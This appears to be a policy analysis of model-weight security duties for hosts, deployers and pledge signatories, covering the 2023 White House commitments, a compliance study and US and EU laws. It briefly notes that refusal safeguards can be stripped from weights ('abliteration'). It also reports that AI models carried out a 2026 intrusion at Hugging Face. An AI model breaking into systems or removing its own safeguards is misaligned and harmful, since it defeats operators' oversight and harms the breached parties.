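# Model weight security obligations for companies that do not train frontier models

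## Model weights and the companies that hold them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model is a very long calculation. Software turns text into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds other learned numbers called biases, and feeds the result into another layer that does the same. After many layers, it produces a score for every fragment of text that might come next. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the scores fit the examples. The word "weights" usually covers all the learned numbers, including biases, and RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, uses it this way.

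Training produces a file or set of files, which can be large. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to the news digest *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. RAND sees some security benefit in sizes like this, because theft on that scale is easier to monitor or prevent. Still, 2.8 terabytes fits on one hard disk, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

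A weight-security obligation is a duty to protect a model's weights, set by a law, a contract or a public pledge. It most obviously applies to companies that train frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. But companies that train no such models have accepted these duties too, some of them in a 2023 pledge to the White House. Whether the duty makes sense for one of these companies depends on what it stores on its machines. Two companies can sell what looks like the same AI product while one stores terabytes of another company's unpublished weights and the other stores only a password to someone else's service. The common complaint that weight-security duties fit such firms poorly is therefore correct only for the second company.

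### What a thief gains from a copy

Many developers keep their weights closed to the public and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running elsewhere and receive answers. The developer can then monitor how people use the model and cut them off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. A developer has no such oversight of someone who runs a stolen copy of a model on private hardware.

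The thief can also remove the safeguards. A model's refusal of dangerous requests comes mostly from training, so it is stored in the weights, and further training or direct editing can remove it. CBS News mentions one such technique, "abliteration", in connection with weights that anyone may download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". A thief who has closed weights is in the same technical position as someone who has downloaded published ones.

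Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reproducing a model from scratch takes computing power, data and engineering, whereas a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture (the layout of its calculations), which RAND thinks a thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

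A leak is also permanent. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports on Meta's language model in 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed his company's leak to an employee of an early-access customer, which would mean the model leaked through a company that had not trained it.

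RAND describes the question of how much protection a given model deserves as open and actively debated. One consideration it lists is whether people can already get comparable capabilities by other means.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means keeping weights away from people who should not have them, and integrity means keeping anyone from altering them unnoticed. An attacker can easily breach one without the other, by copying a file and leaving the original unchanged, or by changing a few of its numbers without taking anything.

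RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, covers theft and tampering under one heading, warning that weights "stolen or altered" can lead to replication of the model, worse performance or targeted attacks. RAND's 2024 study deals only with theft, copying and mimicry, and leaves integrity out of its scope. That scope suits a study of frontier developers, which have secrets to protect, but it omits the larger part of the problem for a firm that runs published weights. Those weights are free to download, so theft is not a concern, but a tampered copy could still give wrong answers to everyone who relies on it.

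An obligation that refers only to "protecting model weights" does not specify which of the two it means. The drafter has to decide, and the decision depends on the firm's position.

### Six positions

A company that deals with a model can stand in any of six relations to its weights.

| Position | What the company has | Could a break-in there release weights that are not already public? |
|---|---|---|
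| Developer | Weights it trained | Yes, until it publishes them |
| Host | Another company's closed weights, running on systems the host controls | Yes |
| Firm running published weights | An unaltered copy of a public file | No |
| Firm that fine-tunes | Altered weights, the product of further training on its own data | Yes, where the altered copy sits on its systems |
| Distributor | Model files that others download and run | Not the public files, but any private or unreleased ones in its storage |
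| API-only user | Access credentials, no weights | No |

The term "deployer", common in AI law and policy, covers companies in more than one category of this table. It means any company that uses a model in its work or products, including firms that keep weights on their own servers and firms that have never held any. A duty placed on deployers in general therefore applies to both.

Whether a company that fine-tunes a model holds the resulting weights depends on where the training happens. A company that downloads a published model and trains it further on its own machines holds a new set of weights. It may instead upload its data to a developer or host, which trains the model, keeps the altered weights and serves the result by API. The customer has paid for those weights and may own them by contract, but an intruder in the customer's network would not find them there.

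Companies that use a model can still have obligations under its licence after the weights are published. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell the model as a service and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement. This is a commercial term, and it gives licensees no reason to guard weights that Moonshot has already put on the internet.

### A decision procedure

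To work out a firm's security obligations, the firm itself, a regulator or a customer can ask four questions about each copy of each model. A single answer for the whole company will usually be wrong for at least one copy.

1. **Does a usable copy sit on systems the firm controls?** Rented cloud machines count if the firm administers them. So do backups and checkpoints, the saved states of a model partway through training, if they are complete enough to run or to spare a thief much of the work. If there is no such copy, the procedure stops here. The firm has credentials to protect and no weights.
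2. **Is that copy already public?** The question concerns the file, not the name of the model, since a developer may publish one version and hold back another. The firm can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the publisher gives. If they match, there is no secret to keep and the remaining concern is integrity.
3. **Has the firm altered it?** If a non-public copy came from the firm's own fine-tuning of a published model, the secret is the firm's, and a thief gains only what the further training added. If the firm started from closed weights, the thief gets the developer's secret as well. If the firm has altered nothing, it is holding somebody else's secret.
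4. **Who holds the decryption keys and administrator rights?** Encrypted weights are of no use to a thief without the key, and ordinarily a machine must decrypt them before it can run the model. Whoever can order that decryption, or read the machine's memory afterwards, can release the copy. Those are the people an obligation has to bind, whichever company employs them.

Firms often compress a published model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The compressed copy needs no more confidentiality protection than an unaltered one, because a thief could make the same copy from the public version. But compression changes the file's hash, so the firm has to record a new reference hash itself to check the copy's integrity.

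Starting with possession has official precedent. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed, and CISA's notice announcing it, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, encourages them to apply it. According to its scope statement, the guidance is most applicable to organisations that deploy and operate such systems on premises or in private clouds, especially in high-threat, high-value environments. It is not applicable to organisations that are instead "leveraging AI systems deployed by others".

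The agencies therefore distinguish firms that run the system from firms that only use it, regardless of who trained the model. This is nearly the same distinction as the first question above. They use "deploying" more narrowly than most policy documents do. A company that builds a product on another firm's API would call itself a deployer, but the scope statement leaves it out. Neither half of the statement mentions public clouds, so a firm that runs a model on machines rented there has to reason by analogy. The analogy seems easy, since such a firm deploys the system itself.

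The guidance is less helpful as a precedent on the second question. It recommends strict isolation for stored weights, among other controls, and makes no exception for published ones, although the agencies do tell readers to adapt the advice to their own threats. The agencies say they single out weights because these represent the costly computing, data and algorithmic work behind an advanced model. That reason no longer applies to a file on a public website. RAND is the better authority on this point, stating that once a developer has made a model public, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". The guidance is still useful to a drafter because it shows that seven agencies in five countries found the distinction workable, but it is not legally binding.

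### Four firms worked through

For example, a bank whose customer-service software calls a closed model by API has no copy of the weights on any system it controls, so the procedure ends at the first question. The same is true if the bank pays for machines reserved for its own traffic, as long as someone else runs them. In both cases, a promise by the bank to protect model weights would not apply to anything it holds.

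The bank still has access keys worth stealing. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz traced the leaks of two companies' keys to AI platforms they used. Attackers used one company's key to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and roughly 90 per cent of the calls succeeded. They used the other company's key to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Wiz put the combined cost above $100,000 at list prices. This is a real loss, but it differs from the loss of weights. The thieves used a model at the victim's expense, on machines where the provider could still see and stop them, and they lost access when someone revoked the key. Access to stolen weights can't be revoked, because the thieves have their own copy.

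A cloud platform that serves a developer's closed model is at the other extreme. The platform's machines hold a usable copy that is not public, and the platform has not altered it, so the secret belongs to the developer. The platform's obligations then depend on the fourth question. If its administrators can reach the decrypted weights, a break-in at the platform is as bad as one at the developer, and it would be odd to require less security of the platform. Some arrangements release the decryption key only to hardware that has supplied attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what the hardware is and what software it is running. Where this works as intended, the platform's staff cannot read the weights, and its duty shifts towards keeping the hardware and software in their proper state.

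Intruders have already reached weights that a company was holding for others. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On November 9 it reported that the attacker had reached secrets (passwords and keys), datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a republished Bloomberg story, gives the same list. "Incomplete" could mean fragments of files or models still in training. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) uses the second meaning. Either way, these were customers' files, presumably custom versions of published models, given what Fireworks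 sells. The case shows that hosts can lose weights, but it is no evidence that a frontier developer's closed weights have escaped this way. The month between the two statements also suggests that a report of "no evidence of access" in the first days after a break-in is unreliable.

The second question matters most for a model-sharing site. The site stores a great many usable copies, but the public ones are not secret, so a thief would gain only what anyone can download. An intruder who altered a public model could do far more harm, because everyone who downloaded it afterwards would receive the altered file. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face, the best-known site of this kind, suffered an intrusion in July 2026 that OpenAI later said its own AI models had carried out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported theft and tampering separately.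 The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, which is a failure of confidentiality. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, which is the assurance their users need. A sharing site may also store private files for its users. For those the answer to the second question is no, and the site should protect them much as a cloud platform should protect a closed model.

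The last case is a hospital that has downloaded a published model, fine-tuned it on clinical notes and put it on its own servers. The hospital now has a usable copy that is not public, although the original model is. Its IT department or a contractor holds the keys and administrator rights. This case clearly fits the scope statement of the joint guidance because the system was developed externally and runs on premises, in what is surely a high-value environment.

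A thief could already download the original model for free, so stealing the hospital's version would hardly change the danger to the public. The thief would gain whatever the fine-tuning added, which may include traces of the patient notes used in training, since models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The hospital therefore has a real duty of confidentiality, but this is much closer to its existing duty to protect patient records than to a frontier developer's duty to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation. The integrity of the weights matters at least as much as their confidentiality, because a doctor may act on the model's output.

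Attackers search for such servers. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that Symantec, a security firm, set up a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests. Most came from people searching for model servers, trying stolen keys or probing for exposed configuration files. As far as anyone could tell, they wanted free use of a model. A hospital that leaves its server open to the internet will probably face intruders of this kind well before it faces one who wants the weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, adds that large companies increasingly want customised models on their own servers and that these will become targets too.

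### One company in several positions

Most real firms are more complicated than the four above. Fireworks runs published models, which anyone can download, and sells access to them. It also invites customers to build their own models. In a press release on a $1.5 billion funding round, Fireworks (2026) names Uber and Shopify among the companies that train and serve custom models on its platform. For those models it is a host, holding other companies' unpublished weights on systems it controls. It is also a tenant, since some of its research machines were at an outside cloud provider. On October 24, 2026, an attacker got in through that provider, reached Fireworks's development machines and exposed more customer data. Anyone trying to find out who held administrator rights over those machines would have had to ask both companies.

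Fireworks's customers differ just as much. Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to serve published models inside its product (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). For those models, Notion was an API-only user, even though the weights were public and it could have run them itself. After learning of the break-in, it disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Notion had to worry about customer information but not weights, while a company with a custom model at Fireworks would also have had to ask whether someone had copied the model.

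## The 2023 White House pledge and how its signatories scored

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. These companies do very different things with models. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models and keep the weights closed. Meta has let anyone download some of its most advanced models. Microsoft trains its own models and serves OpenAI's to its cloud customers, while Palantir mainly sells data software. All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments, one of which is about model weights.

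The pledge carries no penalties, and the companies said they intended to keep it only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. It gave companies in very different positions the same duty to secure model weights.

### What the companies promised about weights

The September group signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Under the third commitment, signatories agree to treat "proprietary and unreleased model weights" as "core intellectual property" for their business. To do so, they will limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats (employees or contractors who misuse their access), and store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

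"Unreleased" here describes the weights, not the product. The duty applies as long as the weight file stays private, even if millions of people use the model through an API, and ends once the company publishes the file.

Under the pledge, each company largely sets its own standard for protecting model weights. Its insider-threat programme must be consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards those secrets casually could guard its weights casually and still comply. The phrase "appropriately secure" adds no outside standard, so the text doesn't show whether a locked-down cluster with hardware key storage is the minimum or far more than the companies promised.

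All three duties concern confidentiality, not integrity. Their stated purpose in the White House text is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien's commentary on the July announcement for the research organisation GovAI, connects the weights commitment to warnings from senior US officials that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. It adds that the government had already given the leading labs cybersecurity briefings. Only a few companies have models that a foreign government would try this hard to steal. The commentary also notes that the July signatories agreed to release weights "only when intended", and that the commitment does not specify how a company should decide. A company that publishes its weights on purpose therefore does not break the commitment.

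### Which models the promise covers

The White House changed the scope of the commitments between July and September. In July they applied to generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier (such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2). In September they applied to generative models more powerful overall than the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment".

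For a leading company, the two tests give much the same result, since a model that beats its own best will usually beat everyone's. The change matters more for a smaller developer whose best model is well behind GPT-4 and who trains a better one that is still behind. Under the July scope, the pledge does not cover the new weights. Under the September scope, the company has to treat them as core intellectual property, even though a thief could get stronger capabilities elsewhere. The September scope therefore covered more companies and no longer tied the duty to the danger that had justified it.

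Both versions compare a model with the "current" best, and the September text gives no date for the comparison. If the comparison moves with time, the September scope covers no models, because a stronger model becomes the company's most advanced as soon as it is finished. The scope therefore only makes sense if "current" means current when the company signed. On that reading, a September signatory has pledged to protect every model it has since trained that is more powerful than its best model of September 2023.

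A company that has never produced a model has no earlier model to compare a new one with. The promise may require nothing of that company until it has trained a model, or it may cover even a small first model, on the reading that any model is more powerful than none. The difference hardly matters for a company that only calls models by API or runs an unaltered published one, since it holds no unreleased weights.

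The choice does matter for a host. Read literally, the September scope does not require the more powerful model to be the signatory's own. If a company with no models, or only modest ones, stored another developer's closed frontier weights on its servers, those weights would count as more powerful than anything the company had produced. The July scope does not mention ownership either. But the commitment itself refers to core intellectual property "for their business" and to the protection that companies give their own most valuable trade secrets, whereas weights that a cloud platform stores for a developer belong to the developer. The word "proprietary" does not specify whose property is meant.

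On balance, the pledge's wording seems to refer to a company's own weights, and a host could make a good case for that reading. So neither version of the pledge clearly covers weights that a company holds for somebody else. A host's contract probably requires it to protect its customer's weights, but that promise is to the customer, and the public cannot see it.

The White House partly anticipated this in the introduction to the September text, which recognises that AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles in the development of AI and in AI systems. The principle is sensible, but the eight commitments that follow do not assign duties to specific roles. A company that only uses models can cite the introduction as a reason to do nothing about weights, and so can a company that hosts them and regards weight security as the developer's job. Only the first company would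 be right, but the text does not distinguish between them.

### How the study scored sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the signatories kept their promises. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledge's wording. Three concern model weights: cybersecurity practices to protect them, an insider-threat programme, and limits on who can access them.

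With 16 companies, this made 480 decisions. A company earned a point if its own public documents, collected up to 31 December 2024, were enough to show that it did what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. The documents included blog posts, technical reports and policies, and an AI search tool was used to find any that the initial reading had missed. For indicators about a particular model, each company was scored on its flagship, the model judged most prominent or capable.

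Two of the authors scored every item independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. The authors call this substantial agreement, though two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The scores involved a good deal of judgement, and the authors attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to doubt about how they applied to each company.

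OpenAI had the highest overall score, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. Of the eight commitments, companies scored worst on weight security. Excluding Palantir, they earned a total of eight points on it.

| What the company had to show | Companies that earned the point | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for model weights | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 4 |
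| An insider-threat detection programme | Anthropic | 1 |
| Access to weights limited to staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 3 |

Every one of those points went to a company that had signed in July. Among the July group only Inflection and Meta earned nothing.

OpenAI earned its point for access controls by describing AccessManager, an internal service that manages who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Companies scored zero for different reasons. Meta had written that it intended to detect insider threats, but Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that it was doing so. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to clients but did not clearly state that they used such measures when training their own models. Cohere had a general security audit and restricted access to its cloud infrastructure, but Wang and colleagues did not count this as restricting access to weights.

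The line between passing and failing was not always clear. Google passed on access limits because it "applies access controls to ensure only necessary personnel have access", and the supporting document seems to be a general account of how it protects production services. That looks rather close to what Cohere offered. There may be good reasons for scoring the two differently, but one point is an eighth of the total, so readers should not make much of small gaps between companies.

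### The conflict over Palantir

The study contains two incompatible results for weight security. Its abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, and its introduction lists eleven companies at zero, including Palantir. In the appendix to the full-length version, however, Palantir passes all three weight indicators. According to the appendix, it received the points by default because it is "not a frontier model developer to our knowledge".

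Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points. The average score is 16.7 per cent (8 points in total) if Palantir is given zero, and 22.9 per cent (11 points in total) if it is given its three default points.

In the shorter version, published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, Wang and colleagues keep the 17 per cent figure in the abstract but give 22.9 per cent in the results section. They also write there that eleven companies scored zero and that none got full marks. The three statements in the results section cannot all be true. If eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got all three points, the five have at most ten of the 48 available points between them, or 20.8 per cent.

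Other numbers in the conference version mix the two treatments. Palantir's overall score there is 36.7 per cent, or 11 of 30 indicators, but the passes in its appendix row add up to 14, so the score must leave out the three default points. The list of indicators that no more than three companies met seems to count them, because it includes the insider-threat programme but omits access limits. Only three companies other than Palantir earned the point for access limits, so the omission makes sense only if Palantir was counted as a fourth.

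Palantir's score was probably revised at some stage without the change being carried through the rest of the study. The inconsistency matters little for most purposes, because weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments with either number. An accurate citation still needs either 17 per cent with eleven zeros, or 22.9 per cent with ten zeros and an explanation of Palantir's free points.

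Neither treatment is really right, though, because a zero suggests that Palantir broke a promise and a pass suggests that it has good weight security, and the paper has no evidence for either. The natural solution is to mark the three indicators as not applicable and leave Palantir out, which gives 8 of 45, or 17.8 per cent.

Even that assumes Palantir has no weights to protect, which does not follow from the reason given in the paper. Deciding whether the indicators applied would have required finding out what Palantir stores, not just what it trains.

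### Unequal treatment of missing models and missing evidence

The signatories also promised to develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. Eight of the sixteen had no flagship model that produced either, so the study gave them full marks on the four indicators by default. The appendix treats Palantir the same way on weights. The study acknowledges that the eight companies passed "vacuously".

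As a result, watermarking scored highest of the commitments, with an average of 92 per cent, or 59 of 64 points. However, 32 of those points went to companies that had no audio or image model to watermark. If lacking such a model had counted as a failure, the average would have been 42 per cent, or 27 of 64. Companies that did have one averaged about 84 per cent, which is the only one of these figures that measures how well the commitment was kept.

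On weight security, by contrast, a company that published nothing scored zero. The gap between the highest-scoring commitment, at 92 per cent, and weight security, the lowest at 17 per cent, therefore partly reflects different scoring rules. Under a consistent rule, weight security would still come last, but by a smaller margin.

Scoring silence as failure is also harsher for weight security than for most of the other promises. A company has good reason to advertise its watermarks, but describing how it protects its weights might help an attacker. The signatories also never promised to publish what they were doing, except in one commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues concede both points and accept that some companies may have kept the promise without leaving public evidence. They answer that at least one company met each of the three weight indicators, so the others could probably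 disclose something without harming their security.

That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but a zero isn't evidence of poor security. A point shows only that a company described a measure in public. The authors could not test whether the measure worked, so it isn't strong evidence of good security either. Wang and colleagues recount that MIT Technology Review instead asked the companies directly on the pledge's first anniversary. Six of the seven July signatories replied, but only with brief accounts of their own conduct.

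### The hosted models that nobody scored

Because each company was scored on its flagship, Microsoft's score depended mainly on its Phi models and Amazon's on its Nova models. But both companies also run other developers' models for their customers. Those models may well be the larger weight security responsibility, since a thief who stole a leading developer's closed weights from its host would gain far more than one who stole Phi.

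On whether Microsoft shared information with the government, the paper separated Microsoft's own models from the OpenAI models offered through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But on watermarking, it credited Microsoft with a tool for checking images made through Azure by DALL-E, an OpenAI model. A hosted model could therefore earn Microsoft a point on one commitment but not on another.

It is hard to say what Microsoft's two points for weight security represent. The evidence came from a general 2023 policy document, in which Microsoft described security controls for models and said that it logged requests for access to its AI technology. These measures may well cover OpenAI's weights, or may not. The score doesn't show which, because no indicator measured whether a company protects weights it holds for others. The wording of the third commitment gave little reason to include such an indicator.

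This gap is more serious than the problem with Palantir. A slightly unfair score for a company with few or no weights would do little harm, but a score that leaves out the place where another company's closed weights are stored could reassure a developer, customer or regulator without good reason.

### How much a poor fit between duty and company explains

One of the study's criticisms of the pledge is that asking for more cybersecurity around weights made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models. If these companies account for most of the zeros, the low average would mainly show that the White House asked the wrong firms.

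The paper does not name these companies. Palantir is the clearest case. Other candidates are Scale AI, best known for preparing training data and evaluating models, and Salesforce, which sells business software. Salesforce has trained its own models, such as XGen-7B, so excluding it favors the theory. The average can be recalculated without these three companies and without IBM, Meta and Nvidia, whose flagship models had published weights.

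| Companies included | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, with Palantir at zero | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |
| All 16, with Palantir passing by default | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| Without Palantir | 8 of 45 | 17.8% |
| Without Palantir, Scale AI and Salesforce | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |
| Without those three, IBM, Meta and Nvidia | 8 of 30 | 26.7% |

Removing the three companies that fit the complaint best raises the average by less than four percentage points. Giving all three a default pass, as the appendix does for Palantir, would raise it to 17 of 48, or 35 per cent, but most of that increase would come from the free points themselves.

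The other eight zeros belong to companies that do train models, so a duty to protect weights can sensibly apply to them: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI. Some had already published the weights of the flagship model that was scored, so the promise no longer applied to that model. But a company that publishes its weights still has to protect them until their release, and RAND counted a Meta model among the leaks. Excluding IBM, Meta and Nvidia is therefore also too generous, and even then the ten remaining companies have little more than a quarter of the available points.

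So the complaint about fit is right about a few companies but explains only a small part of the score. The rest must come from a mix of weak security, secrecy, vague wording and strict marking, and public documents from 2024 don't show how much each contributed. Among the companies that did score, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their flagship models closed, and Microsoft serves OpenAI's. These companies have the most to lose from a theft and the most to gain from telling customers that they guard against one. This doesn't fully explain the scores, since Adobe and Inflection also sold access to closed models and scored nothing.

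Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments target either individual companies or a particular role in the supply chain, and in the latter case state clearly which companies have that role. They cite a 2024 precedent in which the White House secured promises on AI-generated sexual images and gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to match the platforms they run.

The recommendation is sound, but its effect depends heavily on how the drafter defines the roles. The study's example separates companies that develop models from companies that largely do not. That distinction would exempt a cloud platform that had trained no models, even if it hosted several developers' closed weights. It would also cover a developer that had published all its weights and had nothing secret to protect until it trained its next model. Defining roles by the weights each company holds would fix both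 problems. Microsoft would then have one set of duties for Phi and another for the models it runs on OpenAI's behalf.

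## Which companies the law binds

Since the White House pledge, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that address weight security and carry fines. These laws do not cover most of the companies for which the pledge was a poor fit. They also leave out most hosts, because coverage depends on which models a company has trained, not which it stores.

### The same clause in three states

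California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places a duty about model weights only on large frontier developers. The law's text, as given in AGORA's public collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

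That duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the company manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. Unlike the pledge, the clause covers the integrity of the weights as well as their confidentiality. Both let each company choose its level of security, and both stop applying once the developer publishes the weights.

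New York and Illinois have the same clause. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rewritten version (New York State Assembly, 2026) uses California's definitions and requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all of them (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

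| State | Weight duty starts | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from then on. The model weight duty starts a year later, because the section that contains it opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". Davis Wright Tremaine also dates the framework and the yearly independent audit to 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* instead gives 1 January 2027 for the weight duty. The Illinois penalties in the table come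 from the Illinois General Assembly's earlier, engrossed print of the bill.

The reporting deadlines are of limited use for weight security because, in all three states, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would have no such incident to report until the theft led to death or injury.

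Any duty to report a theft falls on the developer, even if the thief took the weights from a host's machines. The host has no reporting duty of its own, although all three states let members of the public file reports. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer may learn this only from the host, so it needs a contract that requires the host to notify it quickly.

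*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads these laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, so being based elsewhere would not exempt a developer. It adds that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, more developers will come under these laws even without amendments.

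### What counts as training a frontier model

A cloud platform could store several developers' closed frontier models and owe none of these duties, as long as it had never trained one itself. Some of the largest platforms do train their own, but the framework applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". This phrase has the same problem as the pledge's reference to a company's own intellectual property, because it most naturally means models that the company developed. If Microsoft trained a model large enough to qualify, its framework would have to cover that model, but probably not the OpenAI models it runs for customers.

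A company that buys a model but has trained none itself does not meet the definition of a frontier developer, even though it may now have the only copy. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to renew their filings when a model's ownership changes, so the legislators had considered sales.

It is harder to tell whether the laws cover a company that fine-tunes a model, because all three count both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. For example, a bank with $2 billion in revenue might download a published model that its developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then train it further with 10²² of its own. The test in California and New York is whether "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The bank has used one ten-thousandth of that amount, so it is not a frontier developer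 under either law.

Illinois left those words out. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the specifications include the computing power used in the original training run. Someone could argue that the bank has trained a model of slightly more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations and now holds its unreleased weights. The bank would then need a framework and an annual audit. The legislature probably did not intend this, since it took nearly everything else from California, and "using" most naturally refers to the bank's own computing. Still, a large company that fine-tunes very large published models in Illinois should get advice on this before 2028.

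From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years. However, the department's task is limited to those three terms, and covering companies that only store a frontier model would need more than a new threshold.

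### The penalty on "any person"

New York and Illinois each have a provision that might seem to reach hosts. In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the penalty of $1,000 a day applies when "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, and cloud platforms operate models. The engrossed Illinois text is almost identical.

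The provision is narrower when read as a whole, because the penalty accrues for each day a company fails to file a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires only large frontier developers to file. "Large frontier model" is also undefined, which suggests loose drafting rather than a plan to cover a new group of companies.

Even on the wider reading, this would be a duty to have paperwork on file and would not require protecting weights. Both states will publish lists of the developers that have filed. A host can remove most of the risk by checking for a developer's name before it agrees to run a model, which takes almost no effort.

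### Article 55 and the European code

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue, so it can require a small developer to secure its model weights even when California law does not.

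Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't mention weights, but recital 115, which explains the article's purpose, lists securing them as one way to protect a model against theft and leaks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

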